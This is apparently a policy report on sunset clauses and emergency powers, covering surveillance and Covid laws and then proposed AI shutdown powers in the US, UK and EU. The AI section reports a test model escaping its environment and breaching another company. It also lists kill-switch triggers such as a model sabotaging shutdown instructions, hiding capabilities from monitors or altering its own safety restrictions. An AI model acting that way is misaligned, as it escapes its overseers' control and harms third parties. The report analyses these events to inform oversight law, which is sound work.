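*Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) covers 48 mostly autocratic states from 1970 to 2014. Governments declared emergencies more often where the constitution made this politically easy. They were also more likely to increase repression after terrorist attacks where the constitution gave them wide discretion. The study does not isolate the effect of a time limit.

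### Do expiry dates strengthen the legislature?

During a debate on import duties in the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that if the law had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Gersen (2007) builds a general theory on this point in *Temporary Legislation*. A permanent law stays in force unless both chambers and the president agree to repeal it, whereas a temporary law ends unless they agree to renew it. Temporary laws therefore shift power from the executive to the legislature.

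Gerry's argument fits what happened to section 702 in June 2026, when a majority of the House ended a power that the president wanted to keep. But the shift in power matters only if legislators are willing to oppose the executive. British governments almost always won their renewal votes because they controlled the House of Commons, whereas Canada's government lost in 2007 because it lacked a majority. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) calls sunset laws a key tool for American state legislatures that face a dominant executive.

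Gersen also expects temporary laws to improve decisions. Legislators have at least as much information at the expiry date as when they first voted, and a second vote is most valuable when the first was likely to be wrong. Investors do the same when they fund a new company in stages and can stop after each one. A second vote also encourages lobbyists to be honest, because legislators can punish those who misled them the first time.

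He recognises that this fails if legislators pay little attention to a law because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) rejects the argument more broadly and finds that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The four extensions of section 215 between 2009 and 2011 support her, because many members of Congress did not know about the phone records programme and so could not punish the agency running it.

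Molloy and colleagues argue that sunset clauses work only if they are well drafted and the review is substantial. In his foreword to their study, Norton warns that legislators who are promised a review may take much of a bill on trust, and that the review may then be perfunctory.

Reviews have a mixed record. Britain's independent review of surveillance in 2015 helped shape the permanent law but did not prevent it. France's evaluation of AI video surveillance was inconclusive, and the government cited this as a reason to continue the trial. The most effective review was the American oversight board's 2014 report on phone records. That report followed a leak, and the sunset clause had not required it.

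Temporary laws in general seem to end more often than emergency laws do. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all laws in the first Knesset, which sat from 1949, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, which ended in 2015.

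This need not contradict Finn's finding that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire, because the two scholars studied different kinds of law. A minister who lets a security power lapse may be blamed for the next attack, but few ministers would fear blame for letting a minor regulatory experiment end. Australia puts a ten-year limit on most of its regulations, and an official review found that this system worked well overall.

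### Do they make harsh laws easier to pass?

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunset clauses make the problem worse. Legislators who worry about civil liberties accept a harsh law because it will expire. When the date comes, the threat has not faded as they expected and the president still dominates security policy, so they renew the law. *Approach with Caution* (Molloy, 2021) warns of the same danger in Covid laws that lacked effective review.

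Britain's control orders are a good example of the first step. The House of Lords accepted them in 2005 in return for a yearly vote, and few members of the House of Commons came to the first debate. The Patriot Act is a weaker example because its supporters hardly needed a concession in the US Senate, where it passed by 98 votes to 1.

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments that tested the paradox by asking Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects.

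In the first experiment, 1,206 participants read about either a new policy or one that had been in force for between six months and five years. Of those who read about a new policy, 59.2 percent approved it. Of those who read about an existing one, 74.8 percent wanted to continue it, although they had no information about whether it worked. How long the policy had existed made little difference.

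The evidence that an expiry date wins support was weaker. When participants saw only one version of a new policy, 60.2 percent approved a temporary one and 55 percent a permanent one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, 395 participants could reject the policy, accept it for one of three temporary periods, or make it permanent. About 44 percent chose a temporary period, 17.5 percent chose the permanent policy and 38.7 percent rejected it altogether. An expiry date therefore seems to attract support mainly when people see it as a compromise.

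In the second experiment, about 11 percent of those who had rejected the policy outright accepted it for six months. Motsenok and colleagues point out that such a shift could decide a close vote. But overall approval in that group was lower for the six-month version (43.2 percent) than for the unlimited one (52.6 percent), because some supporters of the policy rejected the six-month version.

The participants were members of the public and faced no party discipline, lobbying or risk of blame. They may also have assumed that an existing policy had worked. Still, the first experiment supports the second half of Berman's argument, that a measure becomes easier to approve once it exists.

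### The odds of surviving repeated renewals

Suppose each renewal of a power succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened at earlier renewals. The power then survives *n* renewals with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.95, its chance of surviving is about 77 percent for five renewals and 60 percent for ten. Congress extended or replaced its two main surveillance powers on 16 of 20 expiry dates, a rate of 0.8. At that rate, the chance of surviving five renewals would be 33 percent.

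Frequent renewals can be a weaker safeguard than this calculation implies. Israel's phone-tracking law required one every three weeks, or about 17 a year. With *p* at 0.95, the power would have only a 42 percent chance of lasting a year, but in practice the renewals were almost automatic.

The formula fails because renewals are not independent. The experiments suggest that once people have approved a measure, they or others are more likely to approve it again. If the first vote determined all the later ones, a measure's chance of surviving five votes would stay at 95 percent.

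Several expiry dates can also belong to one dispute. Congress faced three Patriot Act deadlines in ten weeks in 2005 and 2006, and three section 702 deadlines in eight weeks in 2026, but those six deadlines represent roughly two decisions. An election or a leak can also change the likely outcome of every later vote, as the Snowden disclosures did for votes on phone records.

Long runs of renewals can also mislead because some powers may be easier to renew than others. If half of all powers had a 0.99 chance at each renewal and the other half a 0.91 chance, the average would again be 0.95, but about 48 percent would survive 20 renewals, compared with 36 percent if every power had a 0.95 chance. About five in six of the survivors would come from the group with the better odds. Someone who studied only the survivors might conclude that powers become entrenched as they age, although no power's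 chances had changed. Britain's terrorism act, which lasted 26 years in various versions, may have been easy to renew from the start.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that legislators will restore a lapsed power. Congress reversed two of its four surveillance lapses, in 2008 and 2015, and Canada restored its investigative powers after six years.

### Should each renewal need a larger majority?

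In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes making renewals harder over time. After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, each two-month renewal would need a larger majority, starting at 60 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent for every renewal after that. Opposition members would hold most seats on the oversight committees and have immediate access to all documents.

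Ackerman argues that requiring larger majorities to renew an emergency would put it "on the path to extinction", because few governments can keep the support of 80 percent of a legislature for long. He also expects the executive to use its powers more carefully if it will soon need the opposition's votes.

The outcome of past votes would have depended on the threshold and on whether it applied to votes cast or to all members. Britain's Coronavirus Act won 93 percent of the votes cast in September 2020 and 86 percent in March 2021, so it would have passed even the highest threshold, 80 percent. Those majorities were 51 and 74 percent of all 650 MPs, so both would have failed if the 80 percent threshold had applied to all members. The House of Representatives backed a three-year renewal of section 702 in April 2026 with 55 percent of the votes, which would have fallen short of a 60 percent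 threshold.

A higher threshold would also give small groups more leverage. At 80 percent, any 21 of the 100 US senators could refuse to renew a power until they won an unrelated concession. Ackerman had in mind mass detention after an attack, where wrongly keeping the power is especially harmful. His proposal is less suited to a routine surveillance law.

Ackerman rejects a fixed maximum like Poland's, where the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days and the lower house can extend it once, by 60 days. He fears that a limit that applies regardless of actual conditions is "an invitation to lawlessness", since officials who still face a danger may act without legal authority. Two Senate committee chairs came close to what he feared just before section 702 lapsed, when they asked for a draft executive order that could fill the gap. A legislature can also easily avoid a limit in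 an ordinary statute by passing another statute, as Scotland's parliament did when it passed a new coronavirus act before the old one reached its "absolute limit".

### Two powers that lapsed while people still wanted them

A strict expiry date can end a useful power because of a dispute that has little to do with it. The American law on sharing information about cyberattacks reached its ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, just before a federal government shutdown. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset*, sharing remained legal, but companies could no longer rely on the law's protection from liability or its exemption from freedom of information requests.

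Congress restored the law on 12 November in the bill that ended the shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, 2025). It then lapsed for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. That extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A company that shared data during the first lapse therefore took a legal risk at the time, though the extension later protected it.

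The interruptions still made it hard for companies to plan around the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, and he blamed lower staffing and funding for a fall in government alerts.

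In November 2026 business groups argued that AI had made fast information sharing more urgent, because attackers can now exploit a software flaw soon after its discovery. The House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension of the information sharing law, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Without another extension, the law will lapse again on 11 December 2026.

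The European Union's temporary rule on scanning private messages was more controversial. EU privacy law normally prevents messaging companies from searching their users' messages. In 2021 the EU allowed voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse material, and in 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. The European Commission then proposed extending it by another two years to give lawmakers time to agree on a permanent law.

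Most members of the European Parliament wanted some extension. According to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, they voted 458 to 103 on 11 March 2026 for one that would last until August 2027 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that national governments supported the Commission's version without changes and that talks collapsed on 16 March. Ten days later members of the Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 to 228, and it announced that the exemption would expire.

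The exemption returned within four months because the voting rule changed. The governments sent their text back for a second reading, where it would pass unless an absolute majority of all members rejected it. EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) puts that threshold at 360 votes and reports that 112 members did not vote. The official record in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* gives 314 votes for rejection and 276 against, so the text survived even though a majority of those voting opposed it.

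Members managed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the governments accepted this. The new exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, describes the vote as both a defeat and a signal against mass surveillance.

The cyber law is the better example of an accidental loss, since a long-term renewal had wide support in both parties. The European lapse came from a disagreement about the power itself, and the version that returned was narrower than the governments had wanted. It is unclear how much abuse went undetected during the lapse, but even a short gap could matter a great deal to a child who appears in an abuser's messages.

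### The cases compared

The table compares 12 measures at an expiry date. A simple majority was enough unless otherwise noted, although the US Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. "Dependence" means how much officials relied on the measure.

| Measure | Who had to act to continue it | Dependence | Published evidence of use | Court rulings | Had demand fallen? | Replacement law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
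| US bulk phone records, 2015 | Congress and president | High, by the agency's account | Leak and watchdog report | Against | No | Yes | Bulk collection ended |
| US section 702, 2026 | Congress and president | High | Incomplete search counts | None on this lapse | No | None agreed | Statute lapsed; collection continues |
| US cyber information sharing, 2025 | Congress and president | Moderate | Mostly industry accounts | None | No | None agreed | Lapsed twice, then restored |
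| US declared emergencies | President alone | High for sanctions | Published orders | Against tariffs | Rarely | For chip exports, 2018 | Most renewed yearly |
| Israel: phone tracking, 2021 | Government and a parliamentary committee | High, then falling | Error rates | Narrowed it | Yes | No | Ended; returned for five days |
| Britain: data retention, 2016 | Parliament, by a new act | High | Independent review | Against, too late | No | Yes | Permanent |
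| Britain: Coronavirus Act, 2022 | Ministers and Parliament | Low | Failed prosecutions | None against | Yes | In part | Expired |
| Canada: investigative powers, 2007 | Both houses | Low | Almost no use | None against | Hardly any to begin with | No | Lapsed; returned in 2013 |
| France: state of emergency, 2017 | Parliament | Moderate | Parliamentary inquiry | Narrowed it | No | Yes | Milder powers permanent |
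| France: network algorithms, 2021 | Parliament | Growing | Mostly secret | Against later extensions | No | Yes | Permanent |
| EU Covid certificate, 2023 | Parliament and governments | Low | Commission reports | None against | Yes | No | Expired; technology passed to the WHO |
| EU message scanning, 2026 | Parliament and governments; later an absolute majority to stop it | Moderate | Companies' reports | None | No | Under negotiation | Lapsed, then restored |

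Who had to act made a large difference to whether powers expired. Declared emergencies last longest because one person can renew them, and the European exemption returned under a voting rule that in effect counted absent members as votes for it. The size of the majority hardly varies between the cases, so they cannot be used to test Ackerman's proposal.

Falling demand best explains the Covid cases. Among the other powers, published evidence seems to have mattered more than the deadline alone. No power in the table ended for good while officials still wanted it and the evidence of its value stayed secret. But published evidence isn't always enough to end a power. The French inquiry found that the state of emergency had quickly lost its effect, but parliament still extended it after the attack in Nice.

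Court rulings had the most influence when the power was due to expire soon afterwards, as with Britain's detention without trial in 2005 and the American collection of phone records in 2015. The European ruling against Britain's data retention law came too late, because Parliament had already passed the replacement.

Ministers draft a replacement law when they intend to keep a power, so having one ready may be a sign of their determination rather than a separate reason the expiry clause fails.

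### What twelve cases can show

Researchers and journalists wrote about these measures because they were controversial, and most of the measures come from a few wealthy democracies. The causes also overlap. Demand for Covid powers fell at about the same time in many countries, just as officials stopped depending on them and governments had less reason to fight for renewal. Even if each of the six causes in the table were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and 12 cases can cover at most 12 of them.

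None of the cases shows what would have happened without an expiry date. The best substitute is to compare the same legislature before and after a deadline, as with the American surveillance reform that failed in 2014 and passed in 2015. Such a comparison is imperfect, but it is stronger evidence than a count of how many powers survived.

The cases can show what is possible, such as a legislature ending a surveillance power against a president's wishes, but not how often it happens. A count of every emergency technology power in one country, similar to Bar-Siman-Tov's work on temporary laws, would give a better estimate, though it would miss any powers the government kept secret.

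## What emergency powers over AI exist or are proposed, and how would they end?

In July 2026 an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that AI agents escaped from tests and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

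No American law required OpenAI to be able to shut the model down, and none clearly let an official order a shutdown. The government had faced the same gap a few weeks earlier, over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Ted Lieu's office complained in a press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut those models down. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, described the measure more narrowly in a June debate, as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Her description better fits an export law, which controls what foreigners may receive and gives officials no obvious power over American users.

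Legislators in Washington and London have proposed powers designed for AI emergencies. Their proposals include detailed rules for stopping an AI system quickly, but very little about how the stop would end.

### What would trigger the American kill switch?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. In a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those means. The Secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

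Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

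Three of the four require no damage, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. But they could not act on a danger alone, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Some supporters describe the bill differently. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act "when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage about the technical controls that companies might have to build.

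The difference matters for one of the two cases Lieu's office cited as reasons for the bill. The government was worried about what Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could do. A model that is very good at hacking but has obeyed every instruction has caused no covered incident, so the Commerce Department might still have had to use the export law.

The Hugging Face break-in is a closer match, because a model that attacks another company has probably pursued an unintended goal. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and GPT-5.6 Sol was being tested. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the model escaped. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a test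 might count even after its controls had failed.

It is also unclear which companies the bill covers. A company must offer the technology to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The technology must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. If "such technology" means AI systems of that size in general, OpenAI easily qualifies. If it means one particular model, a company would not be covered while it kept the model to itself or during the calendar year in which it released it. The Secretary could settle this by rule, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after.

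### How long could a shutdown order last?

An order could require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to save the model's weights and its technical records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would then check. A company that disobeyed could, after a hearing, face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

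The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but only within 48 hours, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The same officials who issued the order would decide the petition. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and the petition would count as refused if no answer came. Even a company that petitioned at the last moment would therefore know the outcome within a week.

The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and does not specify whether the court could suspend the order in the meantime, though courts normally can. A company that refused to comply for those 60 days would risk penalties of up to $1.2 billion, so most would presumably comply before suing.

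Those two routes let a company argue that the order was wrong when officials made it. They are much less useful to a company that accepts the order and then fixes the fault. If engineers need four months to find out why a model deceived its monitors and to retrain it, both deadlines will have passed. The bill contains no time limit for orders, no procedure for asking the government to lift one, no test for deciding when the model is safe and no duty to review an order. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but nothing in the bill would require it.

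A court could reasonably read "proportionate" as a limit, because a total shutdown stops being proportionate once the danger has gone. But the bill applies the word to the action the Secretary orders, so a court might instead judge it by the facts on the day of the order.

The bill would require a report to Congress on the incident, the order and the company, but it sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote. The power has no sunset clause. Companies would have to keep the switch working indefinitely, and the bill sets no date after which they could delete the saved weights and records. Information companies gave the department would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders might struggle to learn why an order was still in force.

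The press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That figure does not measure support for the government's power to use the capability, which is the more contentious half of the bill. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

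In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely but gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Going to court is slower, but a judge can later change or lift an injunction if the facts change. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and contains no shutdown power.

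### The British amendment on data centres

The first British proposal came before the break-in at Hugging Face. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to a government bill on cyber security. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to take the power to shut down data centres and the AI systems in them. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, backed it but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

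The clause would have allowed, but not required, ministers to make regulations creating the power. Under those regulations, a minister could have ordered a shutdown if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk included large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

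Unlike the American test, this one can be met by a reasonable likelihood of disaster, though it still requires an existing compromise. It also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The wording doesn't seem to support this, because a system still in development is not normally available to the public. A test model that escaped from a British laboratory might fall outside the clause for the same reason.

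Within seven days of an order, the minister would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not have needed either House's approval and would have continued regardless of what members said.

The clause gives data centre operators a right to challenge a shutdown in the High Court only when officials use enforcement powers, such as closing a building or turning off systems themselves, because they suspect that an operator has broken the rules. The court could then cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. An operator who had only received a shutdown order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which judges consider whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Computer Weekly described the right more broadly, reporting that operators could challenge a shutdown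 in the High Court.

Under Sobel's clause, a data centre could not have resumed work until its operator had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another. A shut-down company would therefore have had a clearer idea of what it had to do to restart than under the American bill. But the clause did not specify who would decide whether the operator had met these conditions, or how quickly. The conditions applied only to data centres, not to orders against a single AI system. The clause also set no time limit on orders and no expiry date for the power. A six-monthly report to Parliament would have covered the causes of AI emergencies, but not the orders in force.

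The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June and passed the bill without it the same day. The government had enough votes to defeat proposals it opposed. MPs rejected another amendment, on reducing dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

### What the British government preferred

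Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords in September, after the Hugging Face incident. He proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net". Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem, because so much of Britain's computing depends on foreign companies. Although Boost sells a domestic alternative, his point holds, because a British minister can turn off a data centre in Slough but not a model that runs in Virginia and serves British customers over the internet.

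Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers give "vendor-related directions" to organisations that provide or support essential services. If a supplier's product could endanger national security, a minister could order the organisation to stop using, remove or disable it, wherever the supplier was based. For example, a minister could tell a water company to disconnect an AI agent, but the agent would keep working for other customers.

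These directions would come with more rules about what happens after they are given than either kill switch would. The bill's existing rules on reviewing, changing and revoking national security directions would apply to them. Ministers would have to publish a notice whenever they gave, changed or revoked one, and report the number of each every year. Those reports would show whether directions ever ended. But a minister could leave anything that might harm national security out of the notice, and could forbid the recipient to reveal that a direction existed. A direction would have to state when it came into force, but not when it would end.

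The bill would also require ministers to report at least every five years on how the legislation is working. Lord Clement-Jones and two colleagues proposed shortening this to three years, and Lord Arbuthnot proposed two years. The bill would let ministers change by regulation what the reports must cover. Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove that power, in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers. He also proposed that anyone fined for disobeying a direction could appeal to a tribunal on the merits and would not have to pay until the tribunal had decided.

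Another amendment tested whether the bill covered AI companies. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the online services the bill regulates, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The government moved some way towards them on 12 October, when it promised to "explore strengthening" the bill against AI risks, including the loss of human control, and to look at how companies should report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling companies not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, but it does not propose a shutdown power.

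A week later ministers tabled their own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it was meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the amendment as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with penalties for refusing.

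Smith's main complaint was the lack of time. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. She also warned that regulation delays access to new models, citing research that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. The first complaint is more relevant to how the power might end, because if ministers fill in the details later by regulation, Parliament has to approve the power before it can see whether an inspection order or a testing requirement will have an end date.

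### Britain's older emergency law

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a general emergency law with strict time limits. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Threats to human welfare include disruption to supplies of energy, water, food or money, and to communications and health services, so an AI system attacking the electricity grid could easily qualify. Ministers can use the regulations to confiscate property and ban specified activities, so they could probably make a data centre shut down.

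Ministers must show that the measures are necessary and urgent, and that existing law may not be enough. They must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses have approved them, and after 30 days in any case. Either House can in effect cancel them sooner, because they need the support of both. Courts can also strike them down.

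The regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can make new ones the same day. To keep an AI system switched off for a year, they would need 13 sets of regulations, with fresh votes on each. Israel's experience with renewing phone tracking every three weeks suggests that such votes can become routine. But ministers would still have to keep making the decision in public, and a shutdown would end if they did nothing.

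The Act has weaknesses as an AI law. Sobel's clause would have required companies to install a switch in advance and rehearse using it, but the Act requires neither. The longest prison sentence for disobeying emergency regulations is three months, which might not deter a large company. Governments have also been reluctant to use the Act, and did not invoke its emergency powers in its first two decades.

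### The European Union's powers over AI models

Where "necessary and appropriate", the European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. It has been able to enforce this part of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

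This is ordinary product regulation, and the Commission doesn't have to declare an emergency to use it. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider and promptly review the measure. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

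The article on withdrawing models sets no maximum period for a restriction, but a provider may be able to avoid one by promising to deal with the risk. If the Commission accepts the promise, it can make it binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The American bill has no similar provision, though many product-safety cases end in a negotiated settlement.

The EU's power might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in in July either, because it happened during testing and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers could argue about whether a test that reaches another company's computers is still a test, as they could under the American bill. All three laws or proposals mainly concern AI systems that customers can already use.

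The AI Act also contains exceptions that loosen controls by letting authorities use AI before the usual checks. A high-risk AI system, such as one that helps to run critical infrastructure, normally has to pass an assessment before anyone can use it. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, a national authority may allow its use for a limited period while the assessment is under way. In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using the system without permission if they apply for it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

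The rules for live facial recognition in public places are tighter. The Act lets the police use it only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only where national law allows it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police can begin first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. This measure has the clearest ending of the AI measures covered here.

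The European Commission can adjust technical parts of the AI Act on its own, including the amount of computing above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member governments object at least three months before it expires.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How to challenge it | Limit on each order | Expiry of the power | Status |
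|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Petition within 48 hours; court within 60 days | None | None | House bill, July 2026 |
| UK amendment NC12 | Reasonable grounds to believe in a catastrophic risk | A minister, under regulations | High Court, against enforcement action | None, but conditions for restarting a data centre | None | Not in the bill the Commons passed |
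| UK vendor-related directions | A possible risk to national security | A minister | Judicial review | None, but rules on review and revocation | None | Government amendment, September 2026 |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | A threat of serious damage | Ministers, then Parliament | Courts | 7 days without approval, otherwise 30 | None | In force |
| EU restriction of AI models | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU courts | None, but binding promises can settle a case | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
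| EU urgent facial recognition | Urgency, for listed purposes | Police, then a judge or independent authority | Approval can be refused | 24 hours to apply; then the period approved | None | In force where national law allows it |

None of the six powers has a sunset clause. The lack of one is less worrying in the Civil Contingencies Act, whose regulations expire quickly, than in a law under which both the power and each order can continue indefinitely.

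### Pauses that end on a condition

A shutdown order stops one system, but some campaigners and politicians want to stop a whole line of research. They usually propose a condition for restarting it.

The best-known early proposal was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. It called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree, but nobody paused. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposed a much longer halt. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years while governments built institutions to control it.

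By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from a six-month limit to two end conditions. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions have an advantage over a fixed period, since nobody knows how long the safety research will take. But the statement did not say who would judge whether either had been met. Leading AI researchers already disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, and a determined minority could deny for decades that a consensus existed.

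Supporters of a pause would accept that risk because they think lifting a ban too early could lead to human extinction, whereas lifting it too late would only delay the benefits of AI. Opponents consider the delay far more harmful, because those benefits could include cures for diseases that are killing people now. They also suspect that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. The two sides disagree about how strict the condition should be because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and better drafting cannot resolve that disagreement.

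The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a fuller draft in November 2025. Its proposed international agreement, led by the United States and China, would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Countries would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, one hundredth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report them. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

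A fixed computing limit gets weaker over time even if nobody changes it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>24</sup> in about four and a half years (between six and seven halvings), and it would then be legal to train under the limit.

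The institute's draft would therefore also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. That closes the loophole but makes the agreement harder to wind down. Inspectors can count chips, and chips can go back to unrestricted use when the limit ends. A research ban has to cover what scientists study and publish, and a field that governments had closed would take years to rebuild.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed American bills that take both approaches. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed national AI safeguards. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause advanced AI development. The September bill had not become law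 by early December, when Sanders again called for a pause in a speech to the Senate.

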